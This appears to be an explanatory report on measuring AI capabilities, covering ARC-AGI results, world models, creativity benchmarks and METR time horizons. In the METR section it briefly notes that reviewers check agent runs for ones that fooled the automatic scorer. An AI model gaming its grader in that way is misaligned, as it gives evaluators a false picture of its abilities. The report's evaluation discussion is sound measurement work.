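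Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best result in the ARC Prize competition, where software has to run offline, rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Nicky Case and Nora Danger apply cognitive science more directly. Their program uses no neural networks and searches for the simplest rule that explains the examples. They report that it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using only about 30 seconds of processor time on each. The program is still far less capable than the leading systems.

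### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is closer to what Lake and colleagues had in mind. It consists of simple games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. For each level a model completes, its score is:

(human actions / model actions)²

The result can't exceed 1. A model that needs twice as many actions as the human baseline earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the baseline is the second-best of ten first-time players, and ARC Prize planned to stop models at five times the human count. Under that limit, any completed level would earn at least 4%, so the scores below 1% at launch mean models completed almost nothing.

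The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes why the models failed. Claude Opus 4.7 found that one control turned a container and another poured paint, but never worked out how to use them together to reproduce the target picture. GPT-5.5 mistook a game about combining keys for the arcade game *Breakout*.

Scores then rose rapidly. The standard test lets a model keep only the notes it writes. In the other version, the software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises older material when space runs out.

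| Model, 2026 | Standard test | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) noted that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding mathematical problem. The model's low score on the standard ARC-AGI-3 test came largely from software that discarded its reasoning after each action, so much of the apparent gap in intelligence was due to lost memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted settings like the two OpenAI enabled as fair if all customers can use them and nobody developed them for the test.

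People had solved every game, but the best models now need fewer actions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compared GPT-6 Astra with about 500 members of the public. When its reasoning was preserved, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It wrote the rules of each game in its own compact notation and used them to plan, which the models from the spring had failed to do.

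Astra was still expensive. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, which would be about $139 a game even if it had covered all 135 games in the benchmark. ARC Prize paid people less than $18 a game.

Some of the improvement may also come from practice on similar games, since companies could see the format after March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It did very well on a Witness game with common mechanics, but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. ARC-AGI-3 is also predictable, since the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence and plans to launch a fourth test, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

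### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun thinks the most important gap is in understanding the physical world. His paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) starts from the fact that infants learn mostly by watching. Within months they expect hidden objects to keep existing, and later they expect unsupported objects to fall. A teenager can then learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Animals without language also plan and handle objects well, so LeCun concludes this knowledge can't depend on text.

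He has also compared the amount of data a child sees with the amount of text used to train a large language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain two megabytes a second, that comes to about 10^14 bytes, at least as much as the model's training text. The comparison is only suggestive, because most of what the eyes take in is repetitive, and children who are born blind also learn to reason well.

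LeCun's proposed solution is a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, including the consequences of its own actions. Predicting every pixel of a video would waste effort on details such as the movement of leaves. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the next scene instead. One network, the encoder S, summarises scenes, and another, the predictor F, tries to make this error small:

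error = ‖F(S(now), action) − S(next)‖

If the encoder gave every scene the same summary, the prediction error would be zero but the system would learn nothing. Much of the work on JEPA has gone into preventing this. To plan, the system predicts the results of many sequences of actions and picks the sequence whose result is closest to the summary of a goal image. It then carries out the first action and plans again.

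The programme has had some success. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a JEPA model on natural videos, then showed it pairs of clips in which one broke a law of physics, such as by making an object vanish. Psychologists test infants similarly, by measuring how long they look at impossible events. On one such test, the model's prediction error was higher for the impossible clip 98% of the time, while models that predict pixels did little better than chance. Since both kinds of model learned from video, this comparison works like an ablation and supports LeCun's choice to predict summaries. Meta's next model, V-JEPA 2, learned from more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of robot recordings. A robot controlled by it could pick up and place unfamiliar objects in new settings 65 to 80% of the time.

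But Meta found that V-JEPA 2 and other video models were close to chance on a harder version of the physics test, on which people do very well. These results show that the approach can produce useful knowledge of the physical world, but they don't rule out language models acquiring the same knowledge in another way.

### Learning after training ends

People also keep learning throughout their lives, while a language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends. Training a network on something new tends to overwrite what it knew before, a problem that psychologists described in the 1980s as catastrophic forgetting. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a remedy that they took from the way brains appear to protect important connections. They added a penalty to the loss on the new task:

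total loss = loss on new task + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of a parameter after the old task and θᵢ is its value now. Fᵢ measures how much the old task depended on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is therefore larger for changing an important parameter than an unimportant one. One network learned ten Atari games in sequence this way, though less well than ten separate networks did. Developers of large models more often mix old data with the new.

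Another solution is to leave the model's parameters unchanged and let it keep notes, as Astra did. This is enough for a game that lasts a few hundred moves. It's less clear that notes can replace the expertise a person builds up over years in a job, much of which people can't put into words, as the makers of expert systems discovered.

### Scale without a theory of thinking

People who trust in scale can reply that machines will acquire all these abilities without anyone understanding how people do it. ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence for this view, because general-purpose models went from almost nothing to 81% on the standard test in about nine months. Anthropic has not explained Opus 5's share of that gain, but The Decoder suggests it came from targeted data labelling and reinforcement learning, neither of which requires a theory of the mind. What happened to HRM's hierarchy also supports this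 view.

Four years of larger pretraining runs barely improved scores on ARC-AGI-1, which is evidence against the simplest form of the reply. Even the base models of March 2026 did poorly on it when they could not reason at length before answering. Scores improved with a new way of training and using models, which drew little on neuroscience. Chollet had used his knowledge of psychology to identify a real weakness years before most developers took it seriously, though that knowledge did not supply the new method.

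Scaling up models has also not closed the gap Lake and colleagues described between how much experience people and machines need to learn. A child encounters an estimated 100 million words or fewer by age 13, while a large model may train on 20 trillion tokens, well over 100,000 times as many. Astra learned new games in fewer moves than people, but only after all that training. The gap matters little where data is plentiful or a computer can generate it, as in mathematics and programming, but it could matter a great deal where experience is slow or expensive to collect, such as in treating a rare disease or running a particular factory. A better understanding of how people learn from so little would be most useful in those fields.

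## Tests of machine creativity

Unlike the ARC puzzles, a request for a story or a research idea has no right answer, so psychologists usually measure creativity by testing divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point. People often cited early results from these tests as evidence that machine creativity had stopped improving. Newer models score higher, but their answers are still much more alike than people's.

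### How the tests work

In the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), test-takers list unusual uses for a common object, such as a brick. Judges, or software that imitates them, score each list for fluency (the number of uses), flexibility (the number of categories) and originality. For example, the list "build a wall, build a barbecue, use it as a paperweight, grind it into red paint" has four uses in three categories. If a judge rates their originality 1, 2, 2 and 4 out of 5, the average is 2.25. A language model can easily list a hundred uses, so its fluency score means little and researchers mostly compare originality.

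The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. Software represents each word as a list of numbers, based on which other words tend to appear near it, and calculates how similar each pair of lists is:

score = 100 × (1 − average similarity of all pairs)

Suppose the words are "cat", "dog" and "justice", with similarities of 0.80 for cat and dog, 0.10 for cat and justice, and 0.12 for dog and justice. The average is 0.34, so the score is 66. If "volcano" replaces "dog" and the average falls to 0.12, the score rises to 88. The test usually counts only the first seven valid words. It takes about two minutes, and people's average score is between 77 and 81 in most studies.

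### Models' scores and people's scores

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 100,000 people on the Divergent Association Task (DAT). GPT-4 beat the human average, but no model in the paper's list, which ran from January 2023 to June 2025, matched the average of the more creative half of participants. GPT-4-turbo, a later and cheaper version of GPT-4, did worse than the original.

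Haase, Hanel and Pokutta tested 14 models in early 2025 for *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) and found no sign of improvement since 2023. All 14 beat the average person on the Alternative Uses Task, but only 3 of 1,061 responses reached the human top 10%. GPT-4o scored 77.3 on the Divergent Association Task, lower than the 84.6 GPT-4 scored in 2023, when Hubert, Awa and Zabelina tested it for *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (2024).

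However, results from different laboratories are hard to compare. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) also tested GPT-4o, in some tests at higher temperatures, which make the model more likely to choose unlikely words.

| Model | DAT score | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.6 | Hubert and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 77.3 | Haase and colleagues |
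| GPT-4o | 84.5 | Schapiro and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | 89.7 | Schapiro and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.2 | Schapiro and colleagues |

The same model's score differed by seven points between two laboratories, as much as the supposed decline from GPT-4 to GPT-4o. Average originality on the AUT rose from 3.22 to 3.67, but with only five objects to compare, the difference was not statistically significant.

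Haase and colleagues' percentile figures are better evidence for a pause. GPT-4 beat about 83% of people on the DAT in 2023, and the best models of early 2025, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, beat about 82%. If there was a pause, it seems to have ended, because a score of 91.2 would beat more than 90% of people, assuming the usual spread of human scores.

Other 2026 studies are less favourable to the models. *Human versus Machine Creativity* (Shen and Uzzi, 2026) used data from about 10,000 people and 200,000 model responses. According to HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026), people and models both averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from 35 to 95 and models' only from 70 to 85.

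In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) asked 35 models, from 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, to take the DAT and write film plots from titles. Larger models did better on both tasks, but the gains shrank as the models grew. The team fitted a parabola to scores against the logarithm of model size, and it peaks at roughly 100 billion parameters for the DAT and 500 billion for plots. These peaks are no evidence that bigger models are less creative, because any parabola with diminishing returns eventually turns down. The sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models are guesses, but the diminishing returns remained when the team left those models out.

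Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran 83 models on *AGC-Bench*, the broadest test so far, which combines 67 existing sets of tasks, including stories, jokes, metaphors and scientific ideas. Models that did well at one kind of task usually did well at the others, and a single factor accounted for 81.5% of the variation. Recent models led the ranking, with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 near the top. Each model's score is relative to the others in the group, so the scores can't show how fast creativity is rising.

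The best person still outscored the best model on five tasks that people also did. Beaty and colleagues also found that telling models to "be creative" raised their scores on these tasks about four times as much as turning on reasoning did, though they tested the two changes on different models. Reasoning accounted for most of the gains in mathematics and programming after 2024, so this kind of creativity may have improved much less.

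### High scores without much creativity

A simple program can beat both people and language models on the DAT by repeatedly adding the word farthest from those it has already chosen. Schapiro and colleagues report that this method scores 94.1, against averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models.

Models may also be reusing a good answer. GPT-5.4, the top scorer among the models Schapiro and colleagues tested, included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 included "justice" in all 40 of its lists. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists, while the word people chose most often, "car", appeared in 1.4% of theirs. An excellent list is probably weaker evidence of skill at finding distant ideas when it comes from a model that gives nearly the same list every time than when it comes from a person, because the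 model may just have learned that list.

Models with high DAT scores tend to write stories that judges like, even after a statistical adjustment for general ability. But neither the DAT nor the three similar tests in the study predicted whether a model would give varied answers to ordinary open-ended requests.

These tests are modest predictors for people, too. Schapiro and colleagues cite reviews in which AUT scores correlate with creative achievement at only 0.17 to 0.22, so the scores account for less than 5% of the variation in achievement.

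Distance between words also doesn't measure whether an idea is useful. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) required the words to relate to a cue as well as differ from one another. Smaller models then often scored higher on creativity, while advanced models gave more appropriate but less novel words. The researchers suspect that training shifts models towards safe answers.

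### Similar answers from different models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Across a larger set of open-ended requests, they found that models repeated themselves and that models from different companies gave similar answers.

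In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) checked an earlier finding about metaphors for time with 15 newer models. They found one dominant metaphor, the river, and a long tail of rare ones. Rivers appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of a larger set that the original team shared. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of that larger set. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

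Their more serious objection was that Jiang and colleagues had measured similarity against pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. The software can rate two answers to the same request as similar even when they express different ideas, and 20 to 32% of such pairs passed the original threshold for similarity. Pairs in the original study passed it two to three times as often, so some sameness remained after this correction. But Jiang and colleagues had not collected human answers, so nobody could tell from their data how unusual that sameness was.

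In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave people and many models the same creativity tests. They found that models' answers were much more alike than people's, even after controlling for the answers' structure. The Hong Kong researchers found the same in word lists. Samples of 1,000 words drawn at random from each group contained an average of 577 different words for people and 181 for models.

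Similarity between models matters more than repetition by one model. A person asked the same question fifty times would also repeat favourite ideas, but those favourites would differ from person to person. If a thousand people use a few similar models, they may all get the same idea.

### How training narrows the answers

Much of the narrowing happens after pretraining. Schapiro and colleagues compared five base models with versions trained to follow instructions. The training raised the average DAT score from 77.4 to 81.4 but cut the number of different words a model used over 40 lists from 296 to 97.

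Jiayi Zhang and colleagues proposed a cause in *Verbalized Sampling* (2025). Developers ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train the model to produce the kind they prefer. People tend to prefer text that feels familiar, even when the alternative is just as good. In the paper's analysis, if several answers are equally good, the trained model's probability for each is proportional to

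p^γ

where p is the base model's probability and γ is greater than 1 if raters favour typical text. Suppose the base model uses three equally good metaphors 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. With γ = 3, the trained model uses them 78%, 17% and 5% of the time. A mild preference for the familiar has made one answer dominate.

The paper's remedy is to change the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of asking for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, then choosing one at random according to those probabilities. The model gives its most typical joke when asked for only one, but when asked for a list with probabilities, it gives something closer to the range it learned in pretraining. Zhang and colleagues reported that this method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse.

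The improvement may not come from the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that this method did about as well as simply asking for many answers at once, or worse. When GPT-4o gave up to 100 answers to simple questions, the plain request covered 93% of the possibilities and the version with probabilities covered 87%. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increases variety. The rarer ideas are still in the model, so sameness looks more like a default that users can change than a limit on what models can produce.

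According to *PRISM* (2026), if a model keeps producing variants of one solution, reinforcement learning has little to compare and improvement stalls. In that study, training models to give more varied answers on demand kept their attempts at mathematics and programming problems from converging during reinforcement learning.

### Research ideas before and after the experiments

In 2024, Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford tested something much closer to useful creative work than word lists. They had experts and an AI system propose research projects about language models, then asked other experts to review the proposals without knowing which ones came from the AI. Reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel, at 5.64 out of 10 compared with 4.84 for the experts' ideas. The system had generated about 4,000 ideas per topic, of which only around 5% were distinct, and used an automatic ranking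 to pick the best.

But the reviewers were judging only proposals. In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers, who each spent over 100 hours carrying out randomly assigned ideas. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average ratings changed.

| Rating | AI ideas | Human ideas |
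|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas led on effectiveness as proposals, 6.00 to 4.83. After the experiments they trailed, 4.13 to 4.78, although with so few projects a gap that small could be chance. The AI ideas' ratings fell by a statistically significant amount on all four measures.

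Some of the fall probably came from how the system chose its ideas. If you pick the most impressive-looking of thousands of proposals, many of them will look better than they are. The human experts didn't choose from such a pool. Running quick experiments before choosing would avoid part of this problem, and today's models are much better at that than those of 2024. The study is strong evidence that reviewers can't judge an idea's worth from a proposal, but we can learn little from it about how good current models' research ideas are.

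### Fiction

Early language models wrote poor fiction by professional standards. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which experts applied pass-or-fail tests of creative writing to stories by language models and professional writers. The models' stories passed a third to a tenth as often as the professionals' did.

In 2025 Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes to produce short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors, and had models do the same. In blind comparisons, expert readers strongly preferred the human passages when the models had only instructions and examples to go on. When the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the model's passages, by odds of about eight to one for faithfulness to the style and nearly two to one for quality of writing.

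The models had therefore been capable of much better prose than they produced by default, which again suggests that ordinary training hides some of their abilities. But writing a good passage in an existing author's style is exploratory creativity in Boden's sense. The experiment did not require a new style or a story long enough to need a plot.

### Two arguments for a ceiling

David Cropley, a creativity researcher at the University of South Australia, argued in 2025 that language models have a mathematical limit. Creativity requires both usefulness and originality, so Cropley multiplied the two. A word that the model considers very probable fits the context well but isn't original, and an improbable word is original but fits badly. If p is the word's probability, then

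creativity = p × (1 − p)

This can never exceed 0.25, which it reaches when p is 0.5. Cropley put that at about the boundary between amateur and professional work.

The algebra is correct, but the argument depends on treating probability as usefulness. A model may assign a very low probability to the right next step in a proof, but the step is just as useful. Usefulness and originality can both be high, and then their product is close to 1. The formula also fails for anything longer than a word. If every word in a 100-word paragraph has a probability of 0.5, the whole paragraph has a probability of about 10^−30, so by the formula it would be almost perfectly original and almost perfectly useless.

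If the argument worked, it would also apply to people, since someone could estimate the probability of each word a novelist writes. Reinforcement learning can also make a useful step more probable, even if that step was very unusual at first.

*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes a better argument and supports it with experiments. Some creative work requires a choice that affects everything before it. Someone inventing a pun, for example, needs the double meaning in mind before writing the set-up. A model trained to predict one token at a time sees the finished joke, so it can learn to guess the punchline from the set-up without learning to choose a punchline first. The researchers built simple tasks with this structure, such as finding new connections in an abstract network of facts. Models trained on next-token prediction memorised too much of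 their training data, while models trained to predict many tokens together produced more varied and original answers.

They also got varied output by adding random text to the model's input, instead of the usual method of picking each token with some randomness. This worked about as well and sometimes better, perhaps because the model can then settle on one idea at the start.

These experiments identify a weakness in next-token training, but current systems have ways around it. A reasoning model can write down several punchlines and choose one before it starts the joke, and reinforcement learning rewards the whole answer. AI systems have since found original mathematical proofs, which would be hard to explain if next-token pretraining tightly limited creativity. Next-token training also can't be the main reason for the sameness in word lists, because the base models, which had no other training,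 used three times as many different words as the versions with further training.

### What short tests leave out

A two-minute test can't measure value that takes years to become clear. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in 1866, and biologists mostly ignored it until 1900. Reviewers in 1870 would probably have rated it low for excitement. In Si and colleagues' study, ratings changed substantially after only a hundred hours of work on each idea, and many scientific and artistic ideas need much longer.

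Test-takers also don't choose the problem. Everyone who takes the AUT is given a brick or a similar object, but much of the creativity in science and art lies in noticing a question worth asking. Haase and colleagues point out that creative work also involves selecting and refining ideas, which divergent thinking tests largely don't measure.

Transformational creativity is hardest to test, because a test needs fixed rules and this kind of creativity changes them. Beaty and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark of 67 sets of tasks leaves it out. Schapiro and colleagues give Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy and Einstein's relativity as examples of transformational creativity. Neither would fit a scoring scheme written beforehand, and anyone who tried to change the rules of the DAT would get an invalid score.

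## Capability trends and how to read them

Programming and mathematics have long, consistent records of test results, but creativity does not, because laboratories test it in too many different ways. The two most cited records are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which earlier comparisons of loss and ability used, and METR's time horizon. Both have risen steeply, but judging what the rise means requires some knowledge of how they work.

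### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark can distinguish models only within a narrow range of ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, so people can compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 even if the two have no benchmark in common.

The method is item response theory, which test designers use when students answer different sets of questions. It gives each model an ability θ, and each question a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and assumes that

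P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once. If a is 1, a model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance if the question is one unit easier, and a 95% chance if it is three units easier. A question with a higher a separates strong models from weak ones more sharply. Epoch AI gives this formula for an index of mathematics questions, and the ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Results from models tested on both an old test and a new one make it possible to place the two tests on the same scale.

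Epoch AI's mathematics index uses arbitrary units. Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, in line with the ECI, but that doesn't make GPT-5 15% more capable. Under the index's formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of solving a given question (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by a fixed amount, so even a straight line on this scale means exponential growth in the odds.

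### METR's time horizon

METR's chart uses similar mathematics but measures difficulty in something more familiar, the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then tries each task six times, and reviewers look for runs that fooled the automatic scorer. For each model, METR fits the curve

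ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes. Each doubling of task length lowers the left-hand side by β. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p is one half, which works out as 2^(α/β).

For example, a model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.5 would succeed on 62% of half-hour tasks and 38% of two-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80% only on tasks of about nine minutes or less.

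The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems in a row don't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

On the curve, every doubling of task length counts as the same increase in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* checked this on METR's 228 tasks and found that, for AI, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The leading models moved through the easier range between 2023 and the end of 2024, so the curve probably overstates progress in those years relative to later ones.

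### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026 Epoch AI used both records to test whether progress had sped up. It added two indexes of its own, one combining several mathematics benchmarks and the other using WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. It took the logarithm of METR's horizons so that exponential growth would appear as a straight line. Then it fitted eight curves to each measure, with y as the score and t as time in years.

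| Curve | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant progress |
| Two lines | One for reasoning models, one for the rest | A jump, a change of pace, or both |
| Line with an optional break | One bend, if the data justify it | A change of pace at some date |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
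| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Progress that compounds |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | An infinite score at a fixed date |

More flexible curves nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI judged curves by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors over the next six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It also left out data points to see whether the ranking of the curves changed, and tried four ways of choosing which points to include. One of these included only models that set a record, and another only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The broad conclusions stayed the same.

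For the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best overall. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several of the upward-bending curves did almost as well, so the results don't show whether progress has settled at a faster rate or is still accelerating. The study was also a better test for acceleration than for a slowdown, because six of the eight curves allow only constant or rising speed and none describes a gradual levelling off.

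On WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best, with no sign of acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But the data covered only about a year before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

The three measures on which progress sped up mainly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both, and machines can check the answers. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. The study is good evidence that gains in these two fields had not slowed by April 2026, but the results would be the same if gains were continuing only on checkable tasks.

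### From minutes to more than 16 hours

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The first five rows of the table show some of the results. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and those for Claude Mythos Preview come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
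|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 17.4 h | 8.5 to 55.1 h |

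From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon doubled about eight times in 37 months, or once every four and a half months. METR's figure for the doubling time from 2019 to 2025 was seven months.

The intervals show how much an estimate might change if METR replaced all its tasks. METR tested every model on the same tasks, so overlapping intervals don't mean that two models are equally good. In Lee's reading, Opus 4.6 was clearly better than earlier models, but nobody could say by how much. The interval for Mythos Preview spans 2.7 doublings, which is about a year of progress at the recent pace.

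The trend depends on which tasks are used. Since 2023, horizons doubled every 165 days on METR's original task set and every 131 days on the larger set. Over a year, those rates give increases of 4.6-fold and 6.9-fold respectively, for mostly the same models.

### Running out of hard tasks

To locate a model's 50% point, METR needs some tasks the model can do and some it can't. By 2026 it had too few of the second kind. The larger set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and in March METR (2026) noted that none was longer than 30 hours. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% at a task length beyond the data, and the estimate of that length depends on a handful of results. METR now labels any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, so it is safest to say that Mythos Preview has a horizon of at least 16 hours.

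Adding long tasks takes a lot of skilled work. About four people usually attempt each task, so timing a single 40-hour task could take 160 hours, and METR uses only the successful attempts. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are twice the true times, the latest horizons could be up to twice as high as they should be, a difference of about four months of progress.

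This is benchmark saturation, and it would have hidden a slowdown in mid-2026 as easily as it hid further gains. METR responded on 20 November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evaluations of public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

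Models did less well on tasks that needed judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs clearly useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. The results are some of the most direct evidence that progress on checkable tasks has outpaced progress on other tasks, though the judgement tasks are too new to show a trend.

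### The reliability gap

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Suppose a model is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If its 50% horizon is h, its chance of finishing a task of length t is

p = 2^(−t/h)

The earlier formula for per-step accuracy, with minutes in place of steps, gives t = 0.32h when p is 0.8. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, 4 hours 49 minutes. If the risk of failure were constant, the 80% horizon would be about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

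Other measurements show a smaller gap. The GPT-5 figures in this table are from *tdko's Shortform*, where a forum user, tdo (2025), posted them when the model came out.

| Model and task set | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, constant risk | 80% horizon, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, original | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5, larger | 5 h 20 min | 103 min | 49 min |
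| Claude Mythos Preview, larger | 17.4 h | 5.6 h | 3.1 h |

The 27-minute figure therefore looks partly like noise from a small set of tasks. But in every row, the measured horizon is well below what a constant risk would give.

The likely reason is that tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. METR found that, of the tasks it looked at that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model that always fails a third of the tasks at some length can't reach an 80% success rate at that length, even if it solves all the others. To improve its 80% horizon, it has to learn to do the kinds of task it always fails.

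Users who need 80% reliability have not had to wait much longer than those who accept 50%. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is a little shorter than the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. Reliability well above 80% is much harder to reach. Even if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, a 50% horizon of 17.4 hours would mean a 99% horizon of only about 15 minutes.

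A high score on a single try can also hide unreliability on very short tasks. Suppose two models each answer 95% of a set of easy questions correctly, and are then retested with credit only for questions they answer correctly five times in a row. The first model always fails the same 5% of questions, so it still scores 95%. The second has a 5% chance of failing any question on any try, so its score drops to 77%.

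### Objections to METR's chart

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR's tasks are all scored automatically. None involves interacting with other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or carry a severe penalty for mistakes. METR's researchers rated their original tasks for this kind of messiness, and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this result should have been the headline. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative group of METR's peers.

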